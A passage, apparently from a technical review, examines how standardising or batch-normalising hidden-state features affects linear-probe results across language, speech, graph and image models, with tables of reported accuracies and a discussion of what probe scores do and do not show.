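With raw hidden states, BERT-like models did well on sentences but poorly on the formality of isolated words and phrases, where GloVe's fixed word vectors beat them. Lyu and colleagues suspected that a few outlier dimensions were distorting the similarities, so they repeated the tests with standardised features.

| Test | Raw accuracy | Standardised accuracy | Fixed word vectors |
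|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 86.2 | 90.4 | 84.8 |
| Formality, words and phrases | 68.7 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| Complexity, sentences | 76.5 | 73.9 | 60.0 |
| Formality, sentences | 82.4 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Figurativeness, sentences | 72.9 | 68.3 | 54.3 |

Standardising closed about two thirds of the gap with fixed vectors on the formality of words and phrases. When Lyu and colleagues scored each text by its highest-scoring word instead of the average, standardising raised accuracy from 71.7% to 80.9%, above the 76.0% for fixed vectors.

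They also tried averaging hidden states over several layers. Across all these variations, standardising improved all eight results on words and phrases, by 2.8 to 9.2 points, but lowered nine of the twelve results on sentences, by 1.8 to 6.8 points.

The losses may be due to the statistics Lyu and colleagues used for standardising. They wanted a method that needed no large corpus, so they calculated each feature's mean and standard deviation from the 14 words and phrases in the seven pairs. A standard deviation estimated from 14 normally distributed values is typically off by about 20%. Features may also have a different scale in isolated words and phrases than in full sentences. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the small sample could explain why the corrections had relatively small effects.

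### Sentence tasks with a trained classifier

These results concern similarity measures, but Sajjad and colleagues' other experiment is closer to probing. They trained a classifier on their word vectors for six tasks from GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding. Five of the tasks compare two texts. For example, in QNLI the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are. In the sixth task, SST-2, it labels a single sentence as positive or negative.

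The table shows four of the results. QNLI scores are accuracies, and STS-B scores are correlations with human ratings.

| Model and layer | Task | Raw | Standardised | Top components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 12 | QNLI | 66.6% | 82.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | STS-B | 0.252 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | STS-B | 0.643 | 0.827 | 0.745 |
| BERT, layer 12 | QNLI | 80.5% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

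Standardising also narrowed the differences between models. With correlations multiplied by 100, the average raw score in the last layer over the six tasks is 75.1 for BERT, 70.8 for RoBERTa, 70.2 for XLNet and 60.4 for GPT-2. After standardising, the averages are 77.1, 77.0, 77.0 and 75.6. BERT's lead over GPT-2 shrinks from almost 15 points to about 1.5, so most of the difference between the two models' last layers came from how their vectors were centred and scaled.

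RoBERTa's last layer improved here, although standardising had made it worse at word similarity. This fits the explanation that its features contain amplified noise, because a trained classifier can learn to give noisy features less weight.

Removing the top components was less reliable than standardising. In XLNet's layer 11, it lowered QNLI accuracy from 72.2% to 65.7% and the STS-B correlation from 0.750 to 0.536. Standardising instead raised the original scores to 82.1% and 0.828.

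The benefit also depended on the task. In GPT-2's layer 7, standardising more than tripled the STS-B correlation but left accuracy on SST-2 almost unchanged (89.8% before, 89.2% after). The raw vectors were evidently good enough for judging sentiment. SST-2 is the only one of the six tasks with a single text as input, so the raw vectors may have caused problems mainly when the classifier had to compare two texts, but Sajjad and colleagues did not test this.

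They report that the gains in the higher layers were statistically significant. But small differences on individual tasks are weak evidence. For example, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) has only 277 test examples, so an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the last layers contain as much information about these tasks as the others do. The embedding layer's scores are a reason to be cautious about this. After standardisation, they averaged between 75.5 and 77.4, about the same as those of the last layers, even though the embedding layer has not combined any information from the surrounding words. The classifier therefore seems to have needed little more than vectors that distinguish words, and to have learned the relationships between the words itself.

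This makes the experiment a weak test of what each layer has learned, but a good demonstration of how the form of the vectors can limit a classifier's performance. GPT-2's raw embedding layer reached a correlation of 0.763 on STS-B. Layer 7 also gave each word its own vector, but the classifier reached only 0.252 until Sajjad and colleagues standardised the features.

### Would a linear probe suffer more?

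The classifier in these experiments was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. With two layers of 1,024 units, it was much more powerful than a linear probe. Sajjad and colleagues reason that if even this classifier needs normalised features, a linear one is "likely to be more vulnerable to the variance in the features". They did not compare a linear probe's accuracy with and without normalisation.

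The inference may not always hold. A BiLSTM controls its memory with gates, which convert weighted sums of the inputs into values between 0 and 1. Very large inputs can push a gate to one end of that range, where it barely responds to training. A linear probe has no gates, and its training loss has no poor local minima. The very high variance of GPT-2's middle layers may therefore have hindered the BiLSTM more than it would hinder a well-trained linear probe.

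The inputs were also unusual for a probing study because each one averaged a word's hidden states over 50 to 200 sentences. Probes for part of speech or tense normally use the hidden state from a single sentence. Averaging removes most of the information specific to any one sentence, including whether "walk" is a noun or a verb there.

The inference is more convincing for linear probes with a weight penalty or a short training budget, because it follows from the arithmetic of both methods that a small feature can lose its influence. But we can't predict how much a linear probe would gain on part of speech from a BiLSTM's 16-point gain on QNLI.

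### Which neurons a linear classifier selects

In one experiment, Sajjad and colleagues used a linear classifier to find out which neurons (features) it relied on. The method, linguistic correlation analysis, trains the classifier to predict a property and ranks neurons by the size of their weights. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) describes two versions. The original gives every label an equal share of the top neurons, and a simpler one sorts neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels.

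Sajjad and colleagues probed for part of speech. They joined the embedding layer and all 12 layers into one vector of 13 × 768 = 9,984 features, and this time used hidden states from individual sentences without averaging them. The classifier had an elastic-net penalty, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties.

BERT's last layer contributed fewer top neurons than any other layer with raw features, but was among the layers that contributed most after standardising. In XLNet, the raw ranking contained no neurons from the embedding layer and was dominated by layer 1. After standardising, the embedding layer contributed the most neurons and layer 1 relatively few.

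A simplified calculation shows how a penalty can produce such changes. Take a balanced label coded as +1 and −1, and a feature with standard deviation s and a positive correlation r with the label. Assume that the features have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated with one another. For each weight w, the classifier minimises half the average squared error plus λ₁|w| + (λ₂/2)w². The solution is

w = (rs − λ₁) / (s² + λ₂)

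if rs is greater than λ₁, and zero otherwise. The table gives the weights of four equally informative features, each with r = 0.5, when both penalties are 0.01.

| Standard deviation | Weight on raw feature | Weight on standardised feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.485 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.485 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.485 |

The L1 penalty eliminates the smallest feature. The largest feature stays in the model but ranks low, because it needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. The top-ranked raw feature is of intermediate size, and a different penalty would favour a different size. A layer can therefore contribute few neurons because its features are either too small or too large, and the ranking alone does not show which happened in BERT's last layer.

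Because of the residual stream, neighbouring layers also contain much of the same information. If layer 1 holds a copy of a signal in the embedding layer at twice the scale, the classifier needs only half the weight to use that copy. The penalty therefore favours the larger copy, and its L1 part can set the smaller copy's weight to zero. Standardising gives both copies the same scale, so the penalty no longer favours either. This could explain why XLNet's top neurons moved from layer 1 to the embedding layer.

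In such a case, the ranking would change but the classifier's accuracy would not, because the classifier could already read the signal from the other layer. Sajjad and colleagues report where the top neurons came from but not how accurately the classifier predicted part of speech. Their experiment therefore shows that scale affects which neurons the method selects, but not that the classifier missed any information without normalisation.

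Even accuracy would not have settled which ranking was better. Antverg and Belinkov compared ways of ranking neurons in multilingual BERT across 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical property, such as gender or tense. They used the usual test of a ranking, which is to give a classifier only the top-ranked neurons and measure its accuracy. In more than half of the combinations, one type of classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking, so the score depended as much on the classifier as on the neurons.

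They also proposed a way to rank neurons without a classifier. It averages the hidden states for each value of a property, such as singular and plural, and ranks neurons by how much these averages differ. This method also depends on scale, but in a simpler way, because multiplying a feature by ten always multiplies its score by ten.

Antverg and Belinkov tested which neurons the model uses by shifting the top-ranked neurons towards their average for a different value and checking whether the model's output changed to match, for example from a singular noun to its plural. For grammatical number in Spanish, in BERT's last layer, shifting 80 neurons chosen by the difference in averages had the intended effect on 40% of predictions. With neurons chosen by the linear classifier's weights, the effect levelled off at 23%, after shifting 150 neurons.

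Part of this advantage may come from the design of the test, because the shift is largest in the neurons whose averages differ most. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss large features as artefacts. Sajjad and colleagues similarly argue that a neuron's variance may indicate how important it is to the model, and that standardising would remove that signal.

### Linear probes on text models

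Few studies directly compare linear probes for linguistic properties on raw and standardised features. In recent work on text models, researchers often standardise features by default and justify this by citing regularisation or optimisation.

*Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses hidden states from Qwen2.5 models to detect hallucinations, gives the usual argument that without standardisation, an L2 penalty penalises high-variance features too little, regardless of how useful they are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also standardises before logistic regression, but says that high-variance features would otherwise "dominate the penalty". This is backwards, because low-variance features need large weights and so contribute more to the penalty.

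*Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes a vision-language model for the answer to a multiple-choice question, argues that without standardisation, the size of the hidden states would dominate the optimiser's steps. The probe's accuracy would then reflect the scale of the hidden states more than how decodable the answer is.

*LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and found that their performance was "virtually identical" with and without standardisation. Correctness is not a linguistic property, but the result shows that features with uneven scales do not always lower a classifier's accuracy.

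Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, compared raw and standardised hidden states for part of speech, without using a probe. They studied 78 English words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk", and calculated each word's average hidden state in each role. They then divided the variation between these averages into the part due to the word regardless of its role, the part due to the role regardless of the word, and the part due to the particular combination. They analysed the last layer of three Pythia models and three models trained on BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words of the kind available to children.

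| Model | Share due to part of speech, raw | Share due to part of speech, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| BabyLM 350M | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 12.4% | 8.6% |

Standardising the features made almost no difference to the BabyLM models and reduced the share due to part of speech in Pythia. In Pythia's last layer, the difference between nouns and verbs must therefore lie disproportionately in features with large values. A weight penalty can hide a property that lies in features with small values, so a raw probe might have an advantage here.

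Standardising also made part of speech easier to separate from word identity. In Pythia 1.4B, the overlap between the directions that distinguish words and the direction that distinguishes nouns from verbs fell from 0.0234 to 0.0055, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. One of the two effects could raise a probe's accuracy while the other lowers it, so we cannot tell from these figures whether accuracy would rise or fall overall.

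For some properties, raw accuracy is already too high for normalisation to improve it much. Li and Subramani decoded English inflection with 90 to 100% accuracy at nearly every depth of the models they tested, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has extreme activations, so normalisation could add at most a few points in most layers. Turkish inflection leaves somewhat more room, at roughly 80 to 90%.

For Turkish, the accuracy of linear probes at identifying lexemes fell from 95% in early layers to 25% in late ones. Li and Subramani also trained small neural networks on the same hidden states. Their accuracy was slightly higher but declined similarly, so the decline does not depend on one type of probe. But both types received raw features, so standardising the features could still change how much word identity the late layers appear to lose.

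### Linear probes on speech models

Researchers who study speech models also routinely standardise features. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two models trained on unlabelled recordings, for words and phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words). The features they call "raw" are already standardised. They cite earlier work suggesting that standardisation does not harm the encoding of phonemes or words, and may improve it.

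They did omit standardisation in one check, but only after trying to remove phoneme information by subtracting what a regression predicted from the phoneme labels. In HuBERT's layer 6, a linear probe could then identify 71% of phonemes, compared with 29% when they standardised first. The subtraction uses the correct labels and seems to have left traces of them in the features. In the last convolutional layer, before the transformer layers, it raised accuracy from 46% to 78% even with standardised features. The layer 6 result therefore does not mean that raw features are better for probing.

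The clearest direct comparison is in an older study, *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing* (2021). Van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues used a speech model trained to distinguish the true continuation of a recording from false ones. They trained probes on short slices of its output to predict the speech sound, the speaker and the speaker's gender, with and without standardisation.

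| Probe | Property | Raw accuracy | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Speech sound | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Linear | Speaker | 93.4 | 14.8 |
| Linear | Gender | 96.7 | 55.3 |
| One hidden layer | Speech sound | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| One hidden layer | Speaker | 99.5 | 89.0 |
| One hidden layer | Gender | 99.8 | 98.1 |

For speech sounds, the property closest to those studied in linguistic probing, the linear probe gained 1.3 points and the probe with a hidden layer lost 0.4. Standardising therefore seems to have made the sounds slightly easier to identify with a linear probe, but not easier to identify in general.

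The large losses on speaker and gender come from how van Niekerk and colleagues standardised the features. They calculated the means and standard deviations separately for each recording, not once for the whole dataset. A speaker's voice stays the same throughout a recording while the sounds change, so the recording's mean contains a lot of information about the speaker. In a separate test, comparing these means identified the speaker 95.8% of the time. Subtracting the mean removes this information from the features, much as normalising within clusters removes the differences between clusters.

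A linear probe on these standardised features identified the speaker only 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing. The probe with a hidden layer was still right 89.0% of the time, so most of the information about the speaker had survived in a form that a linear probe could not use. Standardising the dataset as a whole could not have this effect on a linear probe fully trained without regularisation on plenty of data.

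The small gain on speech sounds is hard to attribute to feature scale. Standardising each recording evened out the feature scales, but it also removed differences between speakers that could have made the probe less accurate, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

*Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023) standardised hidden states over a whole database of recordings and found the opposite pattern, with the states clustering slightly better by speaker and slightly worse by speech sound. The two studies are not directly comparable, because this one used different models and measured clustering instead of training probes. But their results fit the difference in method, since standardising over the whole database leaves each speaker's average voice in the features, while standardising within a single recording removes it.

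## Controlled tests that change only the scale or the probe

The experiments in this section use networks that process graphs and images, not language. The size of each effect may therefore not carry over to linguistic probing. But the researchers kept each network's weights fixed and changed only the scale of its vectors or how they trained the probe, so these experiments isolate the cause better than the language studies do.

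### Multiplying every vector by one number

Coauthor CS is a dataset of 18,333 computer scientists, with links between those who have written a paper together. The task is to predict which of 15 research fields each person works in, using these links and words from their papers. A graph convolutional network does this by combining information from linked people to produce a vector for each person, here with 256 features.

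In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio measured how much a graph neural network gains from pretraining without labels. They pretrained the network with eight methods, froze it, and trained linear probes on its vectors. They also probed the same network with its initial random weights. The difference in probe accuracy between the pretrained and untrained networks is the apparent gain from pretraining.

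That gain depended heavily on the probe. It was 9.5 points with a probe trained on raw features for 100 Adam steps, but only 1.5 points with a probe that used standardised features and a weight penalty chosen on validation data. Most of the difference came from the untrained network, which scored 82.3% with the first probe and 90.7% with the second.

The untrained network's vectors were much smaller than those of the pretrained networks. Before training, the stored means and variances in its batch normalisation layers have their starting values of 0 and 1, so these layers barely change their inputs and small values stay small.

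To test whether vector size alone explained the low score, Copetti and colleagues multiplied all of a network's vectors by a single positive number, chosen without labels so that their average length matched that of the pretrained networks' vectors. For the untrained network, this number ranged from 24 to 26. Rescaling the vectors this way does not change which boundaries a probe can draw.

| Probe | Scale | Untrained | Pretrained | Apparent gain |
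|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, 100 Adam steps | Original | 82.25% | 91.85% | 9.60 |
| Raw, 100 Adam steps | Matched | 90.60% | 91.84% | 1.24 |
| Standardised, 100 Adam steps | Original | 89.24% | 91.50% | 2.26 |
| Standardised, 100 Adam steps | Matched | 89.24% | 91.50% | 2.26 |
| Standardised, tuned penalty | Original | 90.87% | 92.23% | 1.36 |
| Standardised, tuned penalty | Matched | 90.88% | 92.23% | 1.35 |

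The multiplication removed 87% of the gain measured with the raw probe, and only the untrained network's score changed. The other two probes serve as controls because standardising cancels any overall multiplier before training starts. As expected, each gave the same gain at both scales.

Copetti and colleagues also rescaled the vectors from all the networks by a fixed factor. When they divided every vector by ten, the raw probe's accuracy fell to 26% on the untrained network but stayed at 92% on the pretrained ones, so pretraining appeared to add 66 points. When they multiplied every vector by ten, the untrained network scored 91.2% and the pretrained ones 89.5%, so pretraining appeared to lower accuracy. The 100-step probe on standardised features showed a gain of 2.26 points from pretraining in both cases.

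Training the raw probe for longer also shrank the gain, which was 1.0 point after 5,000 steps on the original vectors. The researchers also changed the stopping rule for this run, keeping the version of the probe with the best validation accuracy.

This control enlarges every feature by the same factor, so it tests the effect of overall size, not of differences in scale between features. Those differences don't seem to have mattered much here, since with the same 100 steps, the raw probe on the rescaled vectors did slightly better than the standardised probe on both the untrained and the pretrained networks. The result is therefore most relevant to comparisons between layers or models whose hidden states differ in length, and provides little evidence about outlier dimensions. The researchers designed the control after seeing their main results, and ran it on one graph with three random seeds.

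In a related test that covered more cases, Copetti and colleagues passed each graph through the frozen networks once to update the stored means and variances. Before the update, the gain measured with the 100-step probe was on average 6.4 points higher than with the regularised probe, across three graphs and three types of network. After the update, it was 0.6 points higher.

However, this second test changes more than scale. On another graph, Roman-empire, the same update lowered one untrained network's accuracy from 68.8% to 45.6% under the regularised probe. That probe standardises its inputs, so a change in overall scale could not have caused the drop.

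### Understated baselines and overstated training

Researchers probe untrained networks, as Hewitt and Liang did, to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from training the network. If the untrained network's vectors are smaller than the trained network's, a probe trained only briefly on unnormalised vectors can score too low on this baseline, which exaggerates how much the trained network has learned.

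The error can even change the sign of the result. On ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 scientific papers in 40 subjects, the 100-step probe gave the untrained network 46.6% and the pretrained ones an average of about 66%, so pretraining seemed to add almost 20 points. The regularised probe gave 69.2% and 68.2% respectively, so pretraining had slightly reduced accuracy. Copetti and colleagues took the 100-step probe from the published code of two graph-learning projects.

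Rankings of the pretraining methods were much more stable. All eight methods share an untrained baseline, so an error in that baseline shifts every gain equally and leaves their order unchanged. Across different linear probes, the rankings had a median agreement of 0.93, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no net agreement. A raw probe can therefore rank pretrained networks correctly even when it badly misestimates how much they gained from training, but only if their vectors are similar in size.

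### Two cases where standardising did not help

CiteSeer is a graph of 3,327 papers, only 120 of which have labels for training the probe. The measured gain from pretraining there was 1.5 points with the 100-step probe and 8.6 points with the regularised probe.

The main problem was overfitting. With 256 features and 120 examples, a probe can fit the training labels almost perfectly and still do poorly on new papers. On the pretrained networks, probes with little or no weight penalty scored between 55.7% and 60.6%, while regularised probes scored more than 66%. For all 80 pretrained networks, one of the two strongest penalties performed best on validation data. Standardising the features without adding a penalty lowered the 100-step probe's accuracy on the untrained network from 56.8% to 51.8%.

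The other case involves no trained network. As a simple baseline, Copetti and colleagues twice mixed each paper's word features with those of the papers it is linked to, then trained a probe on the result. On the CiteSeer citation graph, their regularised probe with standardised features scored 46.8%, while a different regularised probe that instead divided each vector by its length scored 72.3%. On the Cora citation graph, the scores were 71.5% and 82.0%.

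The pretrained networks' average scores differed by less than half a point between these two probes. On CiteSeer, pretraining therefore looked 19.5 points better than the simple baseline with one probe and 5.6 points worse with the other.

The two probes also fit their classes differently, so standardising may not explain the whole difference. But it could plausibly hurt by giving rare words a large influence on the probe, even though the training data contain hardly any evidence about how those words relate to the label. Suppose a feature is 1 if a word occurs in a paper and 0 if it doesn't. After standardising, a word found in one of 120 training papers has a value of about 11 in that paper, while a word found in half of them has a value of 1 wherever it occurs.

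On WikiCS, a graph with dense features, the two probes differed by only 0.8 points. Hidden states in language models are also dense, so this problem is more likely to affect probes on word counts or similar inputs than to affect ordinary linguistic probes.

### Image networks under borrowed probe settings

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, kept the vectors unchanged and varied the probe's training. They used seven image networks as released, six pretrained without labels and one (DeiT) with labels, and trained linear probes to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

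Lee and colleagues tested each network with three sets of probe settings, originally used for DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE. These settings differ in batch size, learning rate and optimiser, among other things. MAE's settings already include batch normalisation before the classifier. The researchers added it to the other two, without the learned scale and offset.

| Network | DINO settings | MoCo v3 settings | DINO settings, normalised | MoCo v3 settings, normalised |
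|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 79.43% | 78.85% | 79.33% | 78.83% |
| DINO | 76.86% | 70.53% | 76.27% | 75.26% |
| MSN | 76.63% | 73.68% | 76.76% | 75.56% |
| MoCo v3 | 47.84% | 73.20% | 73.10% | 72.10% |
| MAE | 32.30% | 59.09% | 67.40% | 67.35% |

Without normalisation, MoCo v3 lost 25 points when its probe used DINO's settings, scoring 47.84%. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the network had learned far less about objects than DINO had. With normalisation, the same settings gave 73.10%. For the six networks pretrained without labels, scores from the two sets of settings differed by 3 to 27 points before normalisation and by at most 1.5 points after it.

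Normalisation did not raise every score. It cost DINO 0.6 points under DINO's own settings, which its developers had presumably tuned for raw features.

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in feature variance between the networks, which is consistent with the mathematics of probe training. But they did not rescale the vectors by a single number, so their results do not separate the effect of overall scale from the effect of uneven scales across features.

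Unlike in the graph study, normalisation also changed the rankings. Under MoCo v3's settings without normalisation, MoCo v3 came second among the five smaller networks pretrained without labels. With normalisation it came last, and the order of all five was the same under both sets of settings. This order also matched the one given by a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each image according to the 20 most similar training images and needs no training. This is good evidence that the ranking with normalisation is more accurate, and that the ranking without it favoured the network whose developers chose the settings.

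### Which networks gain

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, tested normalisation on 26 image networks. They used the same typical probe settings for every network instead of tuning them for each one, which makes the comparison fair but leaves some networks with unsuitable settings.

On ImageNet, batch normalisation raised accuracy for 17 networks and lowered it for nine. The median change was a gain of 1.2 points. Nine networks gained more than 5 points, and the largest loss was 1.5 points. The table shows seven of the networks, with their scores on ImageNet and on CUB, a much smaller dataset of 200 bird species.

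| Network | ImageNet, raw | ImageNet, normalised | CUB, raw | CUB, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskFeat | 3.7% | 51.7% | 1.5% | 15.6% |
| SimSiam | 38.1% | 69.2% | 9.6% | 48.6% |
| MAE | 58.7% | 66.7% | 7.1% | 44.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 60.0% | 70.4% | 13.0% | 45.6% |
| PIRL | 58.1% | 58.7% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 74.4% | 73.3% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 76.7% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 79.2% |

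Marks and colleagues conclude that normalisation strongly affects networks with unscaled features, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, and neither helps nor harms others, such as DINO. This is a fair description of the ImageNet results, but on CUB the ResNet-50 version of DINO gained 21 points.

The number of training steps is a likely reason for the difference. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and CUB about 6,000, so a probe that makes the same number of passes through each dataset takes far fewer steps on CUB. Feature scale can affect the result of a short training run even when it makes no difference in a longer one. The features could also be less evenly scaled on photographs of birds, and the accuracy figures alone cannot rule this out.

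Marks and colleagues trained the whole network along with the classifier and found direct signs that the benefit of normalisation depends on the number of training steps. For MaskFeat, normalising the classifier's input raised accuracy from 7.7% to 43.7% with 1% of ImageNet's labels, and from 56.5% to 64.8% with 10%. The effect was small when training ran for many steps. Even a network that can rescale its own features therefore needs enough training steps to do so.

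The effect of normalisation can also depend on the length of pretraining. In *StableRep*, batch normalisation helped the probe after 35 epochs of pretraining but not after 105. Between those two points, the raw probe's score rose by 4.0 points, but the normalised probe's rose by only 1.7. As in the graph study, the raw probe made the extra training look more valuable because its score for the less trained network was too low.

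### When tuning the probe does the same work

If all of a network's features are too small or too large by the same factor, a better learning rate can replace normalisation. With Adam, multiplying every feature by 25 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 25, except on the probe's constant terms and starting weights. Ordinary gradient descent lacks Adam's partial correction for scale, so the equivalent learning rate is 25² = 625 times higher. In the graph study, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.25 should therefore have recovered the untrained network's score without rescaling.

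The raw probe on MoCo v3 reached 73.20% with the settings the model's developers had chosen, slightly more than the probe with normalisation reached under either set of settings. Normalisation removed the need to find those settings, but it did not make the classes easier to separate than they already were with a well-tuned raw probe.

A single learning rate cannot correct for differences in scale between features. *StableRep* is the best evidence that this can matter even for a carefully trained probe. It trained its probes for 90 passes through ImageNet and tried learning rates across a 500-fold range. With its optimiser, a form of ordinary gradient descent, that range could compensate for a 22-fold difference in the features' overall size. Normalisation still added 2.1 points for the network with less pretraining. Differences in scale between features, or large feature means, are a more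 likely cause of this gain than overall size, although the random variation that batch normalisation adds during training could also have helped.

MAE looks like a similar case, since its best raw score in Lee and colleagues' table is 59.09% and its normalised scores are above 67%. But the table covers only two sets of raw settings, neither designed for MAE, so a wider search might have closed the gap.

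Normalisation seems to help little when a probe already works well. In the 26-network comparison, 12 networks had raw ImageNet scores above 70%, and normalisation changed these scores by −1.2 to +2.4 points. But a low raw score does not guarantee a large gain. PIRL started at 58.1% and gained only 0.6 points, while MoCo v2 started at 60.0% and gained 10.4.

A linear probe that scores below a nearest-neighbour classifier is a better warning sign. With enough data and suitable training, the linear probe usually scores higher, and on raw ImageNet features it did so for 23 of the 26 networks. The three exceptions, MaskFeat, SimSiam and the older NPID, also gained the most from normalisation, at 48, 31 and 19.5 points respectively.

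## What a higher score after normalisation shows, and what to report

When standardising raises a probe's accuracy on held-out text, a linear classifier can recover more from the raw hidden states than the raw probe did. This is because a probe trained on features standardised over a whole dataset has an equivalent linear probe on the raw hidden states. So if the standardised probe tags 95% of new words correctly, the property is linearly decodable from the raw states with about 95% accuracy or better, even if the raw probe reached only 80%.

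This conclusion holds whichever scale is right, because the better classifier exists either way. But it concerns a classifier outside the model. A higher score doesn't show that the model uses the property, or that the property takes up much of the hidden state.

### Whether the model uses the property

Researchers standardise hidden states after the model has produced them, so the model's predictions stay the same. A higher probe score therefore cannot reflect a change in what the model does.

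Networks can also encode properties that don't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They made two similar versions, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally large samples of the full data, and then probed all the networks for the three properties. The table gives the results for one type of network. Guessing would score 50%.

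| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead and trained on the full data, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

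The control data was imperfect, since the automatic method for labelling tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time. The probes were also small neural networks rather than linear probes. Tense is more useful to a language model than it was to these networks, because it helps to predict the next word. That is a reason to expect a language model to use tense, but it is independent of the probe's results.

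Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe scores predict how well language models handle grammar. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each probe predicts a sentence's dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The probe's score is the share of links it gets right. They compared the probe scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

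Across the 32 models, the best of the three probes explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and none of the relationships was statistically significant. For subject–verb agreement, which should depend on exactly the links that these probes are meant to detect, the estimated relationship was slightly negative and far from significant. For four of the hardest sets, Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the link most relevant to each pair. The probe's success matched the model's on only 40 to 60% of pairs.

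The one exception was anaphor agreement, which tests whether a word such as "herself" matches the noun it refers to. Two of the probes explained 27% and 36% of the variation in anaphor agreement. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this result is spurious, because a control probe trained only on similarities between word vectors correlated strongly with accuracy on irregular word forms. However, the anaphor result held when they analysed both probes together, so the control probe did not account for it. Still, one success among 13 areas of grammar is weak evidence that probe scores predict behaviour.

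The study compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that any particular model ignores syntax. Errors in the probe scores could also hide a real relationship, for example if the training settings suited some models' feature scales better than others'. But if standardising raises a model's probe score, these results give researchers no reason to expect the model to be good at grammar.

Sometimes a probe does much better than the model it reads from. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* reports an example with the model InternVL3.5. When the model was shown a truck five metres away and asked which blinker was on, its answers were close to chance. A linear probe trained on the final hidden state, from which the model produces its answer, was close to perfect.

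To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden states and check how the output changes. Studies that set outlier dimensions to zero found that next-word predictions got worse. *Probing Visual Concepts* added the probes' weights to the hidden states while the models described an image. In one example, a pedestrian disappeared from the description, and in another, one traffic barrel became two, while most other details stayed accurate. The method did not work for the direction in which a person or bicycle was facing, a property that the probes had also struggled to decode.

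Standardising complicates this kind of test because it gives two possible directions in which to move the raw hidden state. If w̃_i is the standardised probe's weight on feature i, and σ_i is that feature's standard deviation, the equivalent weight on the raw feature is w̃_i/σ_i. But moving the standardised feature by w̃_i moves the raw one by σ_i w̃_i, which is larger by a factor of σ_i². For two features with standard deviations of 0.01 and 10, the choice of direction changes their relative influence by a factor of a million, so researchers should state which one they used.

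### How much of the hidden state the property takes up

A probe can read a property perfectly even if the property accounts for a tiny part of the hidden state. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measure this by reversing the prediction. An ordinary probe predicts the properties z from the hidden state f. They instead find the best linear prediction of f from z, and calculate how much of the hidden state's total variance it explains:

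share = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

where W and μ are the fitted weights and constants. Suppose one feature holds a property, 767 others are unrelated to it, and all of them have a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe can recover the property without error, but the property's share of the variance is 1/768, or 0.13%.

In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a network to output the two numbers that determined its input. Those numbers accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's features after training with strong weight decay, 78% after training without weight decay, and about 20% in an untrained network of the same size. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly in all three cases.

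They then tested image networks on computer-drawn scenes, where the properties were the positions of four people and two animals. The decoding score in the table is R², the share of the variation in these positions that the probe explains.

| Network | Decoding, trained | Share of variance, trained | Decoding, untrained | Share of variance, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
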